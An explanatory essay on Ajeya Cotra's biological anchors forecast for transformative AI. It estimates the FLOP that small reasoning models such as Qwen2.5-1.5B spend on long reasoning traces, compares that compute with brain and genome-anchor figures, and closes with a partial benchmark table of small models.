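# Counting inference compute in biological anchor estimates when small models reason at length

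## What does the biological anchors framework count, and where does running the model come in?

Biological anchors are quantities from biology, such as the number of operations a human brain performs each second or the amount of information in the human genome, that forecasters use to estimate how much computation it would take to build very capable artificial intelligence. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), the fullest treatment of the method, asks when the computation needed to train a "transformative" model would become affordable. Training happens once to produce a model, but running the finished model also takes computation every time someone uses it. Cotra's estimate includes this runtime compute (or inference compute) as one factor of the training compute. Its size matters more now that small models solve hard problems by writing thousands of words of intermediate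 reasoning, each of which takes compute to produce.

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she described this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years rather than every twenty-five. She used one route to represent all the others: a single trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring about such a change. Transformative AI might arrive sooner, through several specialised systems, or later, if something other than computation, such as data or suitable training environments, turned out to be scarce.

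Cotra told Filan that earlier forecasters, including Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, had estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when a computer that powerful cost $1,000 or $10,000. Based on the falling price of computers, they expected this to happen between about 2010 and 2030. These forecasts counted only the cost of running the mind. Cotra thought this left out the larger expense, because someone who owns a computer fast enough to run a brain still has to find the program that makes it behave like one. In her report, she tries to estimate the cost of that search.

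### Parameters, tokens and operations

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many learned numbers, called parameters. Engineers start with random values and adjust them by trial and error. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, which summarises Cotra's report for lay readers, gives the example of a network that guesses whether each of a million photographs shows a dog or a cat, and whose parameters change slightly after every guess.

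A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write one token, it carries out a forward pass, in which the text so far is turned into numbers and goes through the network layer by layer to produce a prediction of the next token. Writing a hundred tokens therefore takes about a hundred forward passes. The work consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and one such operation is a FLOP. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The amounts run to dozens of digits, so forecasters write them in powers of ten. 1e16 is a 1 with sixteen zeros after it, and an "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten.

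In a plain feedforward network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a pass takes about two FLOP per parameter. Other designs reuse their parameters more. Cotra gives a usual range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass, and notes that the ratio stays roughly constant as a given design grows.

To turn this into a speed, she estimates that a model working at human pace makes 0.1 to 10 passes per second. Synapses, the connections between neurons and the brain's nearest equivalent to parameters, fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, which is a few passes a second for a model that handles one token per pass. Human reaction times range from about 250 milliseconds down to 100 for fighter pilots, which corresponds to 4 to 10 passes a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP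 per parameter per second for an ordinary network at human speed.

Cotra notes in a footnote that researchers can often choose how many passes per second a model makes, whereas its parameter count is fixed. Long reasoning traces enter the framework through the number of passes, because a model that writes one before it answers makes more passes for the same piece of work.

### The training formula

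Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a model as a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how the need for training data grows with model size, so K × P^α is the number of effective horizons the model must go through to learn its task.

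A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, quotes Cotra's illustration. A person reads 3 or 4 words of non-technical prose a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process 3 or 4 words. If the model runs on a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as a human does. F is therefore an amount of compute per unit of experience, and faster hardware does not change it. By the same conversion, Cotra estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, read for about 3,000 subjective years in training, because a person would need about that long to read its 300 billion tokens.

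This definition does not settle how to match a model's data to a human's. Reading-speed time converts the model's tokens to time at 3 to 4 words a second. Human-task time is how long a skilled person would take to do the same task. Cotra uses reading-speed time for GPT-3, but one of the examples she gave Filan of a single piece of training experience was an hour spent on a difficult college mathematics problem, which is human-task time. The two measures can give very different values of F for a model that writes pages of text about a problem.

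The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. For a model learning the strategy game StarCraft, it could be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss, and for an animal under natural selection, it is the years before the animal has reproduced or failed to.

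Cotra keeps H separate from ordinary noise in the feedback. If a trainer told an image classifier only half the time whether it had guessed right, the classifier would need more images, but it could work through them in parallel. Making a pot of coffee is difficult in a different way, because the steps come one after another and the result shows only at the end, unless the trainer gives rewards along the way. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

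For the last factor, Cotra's worked example uses the rule 1700 × P^0.8, under which a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. The example is a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She sets the horizon at one hour (3,600 subjective seconds) and picks a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The rule gives about 6.5e10 horizons, so training takes 3,600 × 1e11 × 6.5e10, or about 2e25 FLOP. (Cotra's text uses 1e11 as the parameter count in this calculation, but only 3e9 produces her result.) At her optimistic 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the training run would have cost $200 million.

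Runtime compute is the F in this formula, and Cotra included it in the title of the report's first part, "Overview, conceptual foundations, and runtime computation". Training consists of running the model through a very large number of horizons and correcting it, so doubling the compute the model uses per subjective second doubles the compute needed to train it, if H and P stay the same.

For networks of ordinary design, Cotra derives the parameter count P from F, so a larger F means a larger P, which in turn requires more data. She estimates that a tenfold rise in F therefore raises the training total about a hundredfold (closer to sixtyfold with an exponent of 0.8). If F rises only because the model makes more passes with the same parameters, the training total rises only in proportion to F.

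### From the brain to F

Cotra's value for F starts from her central estimate for the human brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, which comes from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain's capabilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

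Cotra explained the central figure to Filan with simple arithmetic. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. Each fires about once a second, and she equates each firing with 1 to 10 FLOP. Neurons may also do more computation internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the computation inside each neuron would have to be more than a thousand times that of a synapse firing to dominate the total. She acknowledged that many people find this too simple for such a mysterious organ, and put the uncertainty at a couple of orders of magnitude.

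Some put F far higher. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, arrived at 1e21 FLOP/s, which he called an underestimate. The Alignment Forum post *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* replies to him and argues that how much compute brain-like algorithms need remains an open question. Cotra's training totals scale directly with F, so if Dettmers were right and the rest of her estimate stayed the same, they would rise at least a millionfold.

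Cotra's median estimate for the model is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's 1e15. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might save one order of magnitude. But human engineers tend to do worse than evolution, so Cotra adds about two orders of magnitude. Cameras, for example, have fewer effective pixels than eyes and cost more to make, and solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but are far more expensive to manufacture.

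### The six anchors

Cotra did not commit herself to one way of reading the brain as evidence about training. She set out six hypotheses and weighted them.

Two of the anchors estimate training compute directly, without the formula. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplies the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s by the 1e9 seconds (32 years) between birth and peak productivity to get 1e24 FLOP, then adds about three orders of magnitude because machine-learning systems need far more experience than people do. She also gives less weight to totals so small that some company would already have tried them, which moves the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she assumes that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode worm, at about 1e4 FLOP/s, that about 1e21 such animals were alive at any one time, and that evolution took about 1e16 seconds.

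The other four anchors all use the formula with F at about 1e16. In the three neural network anchors, the model uses about 30 FLOP per subjective second for each parameter, as an ordinary network does, which gives roughly 3e14 parameters. These three anchors differ only in H.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 1e28 | 5% |
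| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5e8 parameters, H from 1 to 32 subjective years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 subjective minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 1.7 subjective weeks to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

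The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of the six anchors implies. The table uses the figures from Cotra's chapter on the anchors. Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different figures for the short and long horizons, including weights of 15% and 20%.

Cotra turned these totals into a date by projecting how fast hardware would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. According to Epoch AI, the median date was 2052. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which she released the report, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her projections for spending and hardware prices were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year where she had expected 30%. That error affects the date, but it doesn't show whether the 2020 training totals,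 which depend on F, H and P, were sound.

### The genome anchor

The genome anchor has an unusually small model among the six. F keeps its brain-like median of 1e16, but P falls to about 7.5e8, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. Each base pair is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so four base pairs fit into a byte and a complete haploid genome into about 750 megabytes. Cotra assigned one parameter to each byte. She noted that a more careful version would account for what share of the genome has to do with the brain, and how well a human-designed architecture would use its parameters compared with the genome.

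The motivating idea is that a genome is far too short to list the brain's connections, of which there are at least 1e14, so it can only hold compact instructions for growing a brain that then learns. Cotra pictures evolution as a search through possible instructions of this kind, a vastly smaller space than that of all possible large brains, and human researchers might be able to search a similarly small space.

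In the interview with Filan, she placed the genome anchor halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Under the lifetime anchor, researchers can write down the newborn's learning algorithm. Under the evolution anchor, they have to repeat all of evolution's work to find it. Under the genome anchor, they also have to search for it, but through something the size of a genome and about as efficiently as they now train ordinary networks.

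The search has to find an ability that evolution selected for, above all the ability to learn new things quickly. Cotra assumed that the value of such an ability becomes clear only over about a generation, so she spread the horizon length H evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between about one subjective year (3e7 seconds) and 32 subjective years (1e9 seconds), averaging about five years, or 1.7e8 seconds. Because feedback about a genome's fitness is sparse, as Epoch AI points out, the anchor makes sense only with long horizons and has no short or medium version.

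The training estimate follows from the formula, though the answer depends on how much data each parameter needs. With one data point per parameter, the sum is

1e16 × 1.7e8 × 7.5e8 ≈ 1.3e33 FLOP.

With the rule 1700 × P^0.8, a model of this size needs about 2.1e10 data points, or 28 per parameter, and the total rises to about 4e34 FLOP. Cotra's median of 3e33 lies between the two totals. She gave each input, including K and α, its own probability distribution and took the median of the combined result, which need not equal the product of the inputs' middle values. For example, putting middle values into the formula for the short-horizon neural network gives about 2e32 FLOP, some twenty times her median. For the genome anchor, then, a difference of a factor of ten in either direction is within the method's imprecision.

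Cotra gives the hypothesis two interpretations. In the first, researchers using 2020 methods could, with two to five years of trying, design a transformative architecture that has only about 7.5e8 parameters and runs on brain-like compute. In the second, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only helps to bound how much of its training data has to be long horizon. The network would learn mostly from short experiences, and the "hard core" of skills that show their value only over years would contain about as much information as the genome.

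The training compute is nearly the same whether or not the model is small. An ordinary network with 3e14 parameters would need about 6.5e14 data points under Cotra's rule. If 7.5e8 of these have to be five-year experiences and the rest last one subjective second each, the long experiences make up roughly one data point in 900,000 but use 1.3e33 FLOP, against less than 1e31 for everything else. So evidence about what small models can do bears mainly on the claim about architecture.

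Cotra is "quite skeptical" of that claim for three reasons. The first is the ratio of compute to parameters. A model with 7.5e8 parameters that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second performs about 1.3e7 FLOP per parameter each subjective second, while an ordinary network at human speed performs 0.1 to 1,000. At two FLOP per parameter per forward pass, the small model would need almost 7 million passes every subjective second to use that much compute.

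Some programs have few learned parameters but do a lot of computation. Deep Blue, the chess computer, had a limited set of tuned values in its evaluation function and did the rest by calculation, but most people count it as a conventional program. Cotra calls an ordinary network an agnostic architecture, meaning that its designers need not know much about how the brain works. Cutting the parameters by a factor of about a million moves the design much closer to hand-written software, and would probably require its designers to know much more about what they were building.

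Her second reason is that models with fewer parameters need less training data and so cost less. If researchers could get impressive results in language, games or image recognition from models with so few parameters relative to their compute, they would probably have done it already to save money. They had not, which suggests that someone must first either work out how the genome codes for the development of a brain or invent an equally good scheme without that knowledge.

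The third reason is that nobody knew whether stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, would work on a small set of parameters that indirectly controls an enormous computation. The method changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error, and it works well on ordinary networks. With the small set, useful gradients might not exist, or training might have to run much longer. In either case, the amount of data needed would grow faster with P than Cotra's rule allows.

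She also told Filan that machine-learning researchers had tried two-stage methods, in which one search produces the design of a second learner, without much success. Filan brought up HyperNEAT, a technique that evolves a small network whose output is the connection strengths of a large one. This is similar to the genome idea on a small scale, and he said that it doesn't seem to work well either.

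Cotra found the reading of the genome as a bound on long-horizon data more persuasive, but she had an objection to both readings. Mice have a genome about the same size as ours. If the genome determines how much training it takes to learn how to learn, then a model that masters new video games as quickly as a person should need about 7.5e8 data points of one hour each, at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. That is 2.7e23 FLOP, or a little under $3 million in 2020 (Cotra's own figure is $2.25 million), compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. Many organisations could have paid for it, yet in July 2020 no model could learn complex new skills like these over several subjective minutes.

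This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on one data point per parameter. Cotra's own rule of 1700 × P^0.8, which she had just used for the ordinary network, raises the cost of the genome-sized version to about $77 million, which makes it much less surprising that nobody had tried. Her second objection to the small architecture also rests on what researchers had not done by the middle of 2020, so it loses force as soon as somebody does it. The objection from the ratio of compute to parameters does not depend on the date. Cotra settled on a weight of 10%, mostly because she saw the genome as a guide to the long-horizon share of training data, though not a strongly privileged one.

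## How much compute does a long reasoning trace use, and how does it compare with the brain?

Small reasoning models are still far from the genome anchor's design, even though they use their parameters many times on a single problem when they write a long reasoning trace. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes 30,000 tokens performs about 1.7e14 FLOP, which is about as much as a human brain performs in a sixth of a second on Cotra's central estimate.

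### The cost of a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which do two kinds of computation for every token. They pass the token through their parameters, and they combine it with information from earlier tokens. The first kind takes about 2P FLOP per token, the same as in a plain feedforward network, however long the text already is.

A model looks back at earlier tokens through "attention", which takes more compute as the text grows. In each layer, the model holds each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. It computes another list, the query, from the newest token's list and compares it with a "key" that it has computed for each earlier token, which gives each earlier token a score. It then adds up a further set of lists, the "values" of the earlier tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores. With n tokens in the context, the comparison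 takes n × d multiplications and about as many additions, and the weighted sum takes the same again. The total is about 4 × n × d FLOP per layer, or 4 × L × d × n for a model with L layers.

Over a trace of N tokens the context grows from almost nothing to N, so its average length is N/2. The whole trace then costs

Trace FLOP ≈ 2PN + 2LdN²

If the model writes twice as much, the parameter term doubles and the attention term quadruples.

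The technical literature has the same two terms. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, plus 4 × layers × heads × head dimension × input length for attention. (Transformers split attention into several "heads" that work in parallel on shorter lists of numbers.) Heads times head dimension usually equals the width, but not always. Qwen3-0.6B, which is close to the genome anchor in size, has a width of 1,024 but 16 heads of 128 numbers each, so its attention uses twice as many FLOP as the width suggests. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count the operations layer by layer and also get 4 × L × d × n for attention for each new token.

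*Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) gives compute figures for Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, reading a million tokens. The parameter term is 8.1e17 FLOP and the total is 4.9e18. The model has 126 layers (L) and a width of 16,384 (d), so for a million tokens (N), 2LdN² is 4.1e18 FLOP. Adding the parameter term gives the published total.

These estimates assume that the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in a KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token, and the 30,000-token trace would take about 2e18 FLOP, more than ten thousand times as much.

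### A worked example

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes a good test case because developers have built several small reasoning models on its mathematical sibling. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers and 12 heads. Independent tables in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) agree on the layers and heads, and give a width of 1,536 and 1.54 billion parameters. With the parameter count rounded to 1.5e9, a trace of 30,000 tokens costs

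Parameters: 2 × 1.5e9 × 30,000 = 9e13 FLOP

Attention: 2 × 28 × 1,536 × 30,000² ≈ 8e13 FLOP

Total: about 1.7e14 FLOP

Qwen2.5-1.5B uses every parameter on every token, so 2P is the right count. About 2.3e8 of the parameters, 15% of the model, are in a table with one row for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. The model needs only one row to read a token, but it uses the same table at the output, where it scores every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

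Attention nearly doubles the compute for this trace, so an estimate that only multiplies tokens by parameters would miss almost half of it. At the start of the trace, a token takes 3e9 FLOP, almost all of it from the parameters. After about 17,000 tokens, attention uses as much compute per token as the parameters do, and the last token takes about 8e9 FLOP.

Attention adds a fraction LdN/P to the parameter term. This fraction is largest in small models because a model's parameters grow roughly with the square of its width, while attention grows only in proportion to width. For 30,000 tokens, attention adds about 130% for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 86% for the worked example, 40% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 15% for Llama 3 405B.

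This slightly qualifies Cotra's assumption that the number of FLOP per parameter per forward pass is roughly fixed for a given type of network, including transformers. In the worked example, the number rises from 2 at the start of the trace to more than 5 at the end. That is well within her usual range of 1 to 100, but a long enough context would push it above 100.

### Several samples, sparse models and cheaper attention

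Many systems write several traces for the same problem and choose among the answers. Tokens in one trace don't attend to tokens in another, so k traces use k times as much compute as one, apart from a small saving on the shared prompt. Sixty-four traces of 30,000 tokens use 1.1e16 FLOP. A single trace with the same total number of tokens would use about thirty times more, because attention compute grows with the square of the trace's length.

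Whether to count the compute for every sample depends on what the samples are for. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduce VibeThinker-1.5B, a reasoning model from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. They ran it 64 times on each mathematics problem and reported the average success rate of a single attempt. The extra runs only make the measurement more precise, so the compute behind that score is one trace per problem. If a system needs a vote among 64 answers to reach its score, the estimate should include the compute for all 64.

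A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, so the P that determines its runtime compute is much smaller than the number of parameters that have to be trained. Erdil counts 2 FLOP per *active* parameter for these models. OLMoE-1B-7B, for instance, has 6.92 billion parameters, but only 1.28 billion are active because each token uses only 8 of its 64 experts. Its parameter term is therefore a little smaller than that of the worked example, although the model is more than four times as large. Cotra mentions GShard, an early model of this kind, as a design that uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass.

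The attention term also varies between designs. DeepSeek-V3 compresses attention in a way that shrinks the KV cache but, by Erdil's account, quadruples the attention arithmetic. Other designs do less work. Epoch AI measured how the delay before the first token grew with prompt length in four recent models, with reasoning switched off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the delay grew faster than the prompt did. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, it grew almost linearly, which suggests that full attention plays a much smaller part in those models. Timings are indirect evidence about architecture, but they are a reason to treat the squared term as a property of ordinary transformers like Qwen2.5-1.5B and not of language models in general. In a model without that term, the example would take closer to 9e13 FLOP.

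### How long are real traces?

Thirty thousand tokens is long for a single problem, though small models do write traces of that length. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue, 2025) reports average lengths for small models that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning traces of its much larger R1 model. On the 2024 and 2025 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US high-school competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged between 10,354 and 13,014 tokens per problem across several rounds of further training. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters averaged between 7,255 and 11,507. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, all the averages were between about 1,900 and 3,100.

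So the example is two to three times as long as a typical AIME trace from a model of its size. At 11,000 tokens, the formula gives 4.3e13 FLOP, about a quarter of the worked total, and attention adds only about a third to the parameter term. This slightly underestimates the average compute per trace, because traces vary a lot in length and the long ones account for a disproportionate share of the attention compute. If half the traces had 2,000 tokens and half had 20,000, the average length would still be 11,000, but attention would use about 1.7 times as much compute as it would if every trace had 11,000 tokens.

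The models that Yoshihara and colleagues tested at this size solved fewer than a third of the AIME problems, and stronger models may write more. VibeThinker-1.5B solves most of them. Xu and colleagues trained it with a context window of 16,000 tokens and later 32,000, and let it write up to 40,000 tokens in testing. A trace at that limit uses 2.6e14 FLOP. Thirty thousand tokens is best treated as a long trace from a strong small model. If the typical figure is nearer 11,000, the total falls by a factor of four, which is small compared with the gap between the model and the brain.

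### Two ways to count the seconds

The factor F in Cotra's training formula is a rate, so calculating it from the trace's total of 1.7e14 FLOP requires deciding how much subjective time the trace takes up.

One approach divides the trace's compute by the time a person would need for the same task. AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 720 seconds each. F is then 1.7e14 / 720, or about 2.3e11 FLOP per subjective second.

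The alternative is to estimate how long a person would take to read the tokens the model processed. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the trace is about 22,500 words long. At 3 to 4 words a second, reading it would take about 6,000 seconds, or an hour and forty minutes. Measured by reading time, F is about 3e10 FLOP per subjective second, roughly an eighth of the other figure.

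Estimates of human reading speed vary enough to change F by a factor of about three. Cotra's conversion for GPT-3 implies 3 tokens a second, so the trace would take 10,000 seconds to read and F would fall to 1.7e10. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the web page for Erdil's work, puts reading speed at about 10 tokens a second, which gives an F of 5.6e10.

Cotra's definition fits reading-speed time better because it is based on how much data the model processes. A reasoning model processes every token of its trace, since each token becomes input for the next, so under a literal reading of the definition the trace is part of the model's experience.

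The two measures differ little for a model that learns from existing text, because a person doing the same task would have to read the same words. They differ more when the model writes text that a person would not need. A contestant who solves an AIME problem in 12 minutes does most of the work silently, whereas a reasoning model writes much of it out. Even someone who talked without a break for those 12 minutes, at Cotra's average speaking speed of 2.5 words a second, would say only 1,800 words, compared with the model's 22,500.

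Many commercial models don't show users their full reasoning. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on the AIME, with its reasoning effort set to low. The model correctly answered two problems from 2025 in about 10 billed tokens each. That is too few for any hidden reasoning, and the problems were probably in its training data. On the problems with the same numbers in the 2026 contest, it was billed for 755 and 1,627 tokens, though the visible reply was still a short final answer. Counting only the visible reply gives a few seconds of subjective time. Counting the billed tokens gives about two and a half minutes for the first problem and five and a half for the second, compared with the 12 minutes per problem that the contest allows.

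That suggests an objection to counting the trace as data at all: perhaps the data are only the problem and the answer, and the trace is internal computation, like neurons firing. If the problem and answer came to 150 tokens, they would take about 30 seconds to read, and F would rise to about 6e12. This interpretation most favours the idea that reasoning pushes small models towards brain-like compute, since every additional token of reasoning raises F. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of Cotra's formula. When a trainer rewards a model only at the end of a trace, the trace's length affects how hard it is to learn from the reward, and a clock that ignored the trace would not capture this.

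Human-task time is more useful for comparing a model with a brain, because it shows how much compute each uses on the same job. It also suits questions about cost, such as what it takes to replace an hour of a mathematician's work. But it depends on the person and the task. Contestants don't spend equal time on every problem, and a strong one who finished an easy problem in two minutes would raise F sixfold. Reading-speed time varies less. At 5 tokens a second, a short trace has an F of about 10 × P, and a longer one has a higher F only because attention takes more compute. By this measure, long reasoning mostly gives the model more subjective seconds and hardly changes its compute per subjective second.

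Either measure works in the training formula if it is used for both F and H. With human-task time, 2.3e11 FLOP/s × 720 seconds gives 1.7e14 FLOP, and with reading-speed time, 2.8e10 FLOP/s × 6,000 seconds gives the same total. Taking F from human-task time and H from reading-speed time gives 1.4e15 FLOP, eight times too much.

### The gap to the brain

The table puts the worked model through both measures at several lengths, with 5 tokens counting as a second of reading.

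| What the model writes for one AIME problem | Total FLOP | F in human-task time | F in reading-speed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace of 11,000 tokens | 4.3e13 | 6.0e10 | 2.0e10 |
| One trace of 30,000 tokens | 1.7e14 | 2.3e11 | 2.8e10 |
| One trace of 40,000 tokens | 2.6e14 | 3.6e11 | 3.2e10 |
| 64 traces of 30,000 tokens | 1.1e16 | 1.5e13 | 2.8e10 |

In human-task time, Cotra's figures for the brain (1e15 FLOP per second) and for a transformative model (1e16) are about 4,300 and 43,000 times the compute per second of the 30,000-token trace. In reading-speed time, they are about 36,000 and 360,000 times as high. Even if the brain needed only 1e13 FLOP per second, it would still use about forty times as much as the model in human-task time. Taking 64 samples reduces the human-task factors to about 70 for the brain and 700 for the transformative model. It doesn't change the reading-speed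 factors, because the subjective seconds increase in proportion to the compute.

Large models also use less compute than the brain. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, one forward pass of a leading language model took between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP. At 5 tokens per subjective second, that is 5e11 to 5e12 FLOP per subjective second, at least 200 times less than the brain uses.

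The model in the worked example has few parameters and also uses little runtime compute, so a reasoning trace of ordinary length does not turn a small model into the one the genome anchor describes. This low compute does not show that Cotra's 1e16 is too high, because competition mathematics is a narrow skill. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers with far less computation than a brain, and no one treats that as a measure of what intelligence needs.

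The ratio of compute to parameters supports the same conclusion. The example model performs about 150 FLOP per parameter per subjective second in human-task time and about 19 in reading-speed time. Both are within the range of 0.1 to 1,000 that Cotra gave for ordinary networks, and the lower one is close to the ratio of 30 that she used for her neural network anchors. Reasoning at length changes the model's ratio but leaves it within the ordinary range, some five orders of magnitude below the roughly 1.3e7 that the genome anchor needs.

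The example runs at about 42 forward passes a second (30,000 tokens in 720 seconds), while she assumed at most 10. She allows for this in a footnote, where she calls the number of passes per second "not an inherent feature of a neural network". She expected the long-horizon neural network anchor to need thousands of passes a second, because training would otherwise take too much wall-clock time.

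To reach 1e16 FLOP in a subjective second, a model of the genome anchor's size would need nearly 7 million passes. In human-task time, that rate comes to about 5 billion tokens for one AIME problem, or 160,000 times the length of the worked trace. In reading-speed time, the target makes no sense, because a subjective second is by definition about 5 tokens long.

The compute used by attention grows with the square of the trace's length, so the worked model could in principle use 1e16 FLOP for each of the 720 seconds by writing one unbroken trace of about 9 million tokens, 300 times longer than the example. But nearly all of those operations would go into comparing tokens with earlier tokens, and Alibaba designed Qwen2.5-1.5B for a context of 32,000 tokens. Evidence from traces of ordinary length doesn't show that a small model could make good use of one this long.

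### What the FLOP count leaves out

FLOP measure arithmetic, but a chip running a model that writes a single trace usually spends most of its time reading memory. It has to read all the model's parameters for each token. An H100 can perform 9.9e14 FLOP per second, which is almost exactly Cotra's central figure for the brain, and can read 3.35 terabytes from memory per second. The worked model takes up about 3 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Reading it once takes 0.9 milliseconds, and the 3e9 FLOP that follow take 0.003 milliseconds. At full speed, the chip could do the arithmetic for the whole 30,000-token trace in 0.17 seconds, but writing the trace takes about half a minute.

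Providers get around this by handling many users' requests together, so that one read of the parameters serves all of them. Erdil's formula for the most efficient group size gives about 300 requests for this chip. The KV cache adds to the memory load. Qwen2.5-1.5B stores 14,336 numbers for every token in the context, which comes to about 0.86 gigabytes by the end of the trace, more than a quarter of the size of the model. The cache would be six times as large if the model's 12 heads didn't share two sets of keys and values. Sharing them doesn't reduce the attention arithmetic, so it doesn't change the FLOP count.

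A model also has to generate the tokens in a trace one after another, because each depends on all those before it. Besta and colleagues distinguish a computation's *work*, its total number of operations, from its *depth*, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. A FLOP count measures only the work. In the test on Llama 3 405B, 128 chips processed a million-token prompt in 77 seconds, because a model can process the tokens of an existing text together. Generating a million tokens uses roughly the same number of FLOP, but it would take around five hours at about 56 tokens a second, the speed Erdil's rule of thumb gives for a model of that size.

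Adding chips speeds up a model only up to a point, because chips that share a model have to exchange results in every layer. For Llama 3 8B, Erdil calculates a ceiling of 966 tokens a second, on 11 chips. By the same formula, a 28-layer model with 7.5e8 parameters has a ceiling of about 3,200. If that model had to write 7 million tokens one after another for each subjective second, each of those seconds would take about 35 minutes, and a 12-minute AIME problem would take 17 days. Thousands of parallel traces could perform the same number of operations sooner, but no trace could use the others' results as they were produced. The brain doesn't have this bottleneck, because its synapses all work at the same time.

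Shrinking a model also reduces the time per token by less than it reduces the FLOP. Erdil finds that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of a model's size. Going from 70 billion parameters to 1.5 billion cuts the FLOP per token by a factor of about 47 but makes the model only about seven times faster.

Finally, the formula 2PN + 2LdN² counts only the model's own operations, not those performed on other machines when, as many reasoning systems can, it runs code or searches the web. It does count the work of attending to a tool's output, which joins the context. For most tools, such as a calculator or a short script, the missing operations are too few to matter, but a large search through possible moves or proofs could take far more operations than the model. A small model directing such a search would have very few learned parameters relative to the total computation, much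 like the chess computer Deep Blue. That would bring it closer to the genome anchor's ratio than any reasoning trace of ordinary length does, but the extra computation would come from software that people wrote by hand.

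## What have billion-parameter models achieved by reasoning at length?

The best models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters now match models hundreds of times their size on competition mathematics and come close on short programming problems. Models as small as the genome anchor's 7.5e8 parameters do far worse. Small models in general also do far worse when a task depends on remembered facts.

The table gives percentage scores on four tests. The AIME is the high-school examination used in the worked example, and the HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) is a harder contest. LiveCodeBench v6 consists of recent programming problems, graded by running the model's program. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A dash marks a missing figure.

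| Model | Parameters | Training | Average tokens per problem | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 4 billion | Own base model, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 15,182 (LiveCodeBench, partway through training) | – | 82.8 (2026 contest) | 72.5 | 87.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | 3 billion | Distillation, reinforcement learning | – | 91.4 | 89.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
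| AgentMath-1.7B (December 2025) | 1.7 billion | Distillation with code added, reinforcement learning | – | 48.1 | 40.2 | – | – |
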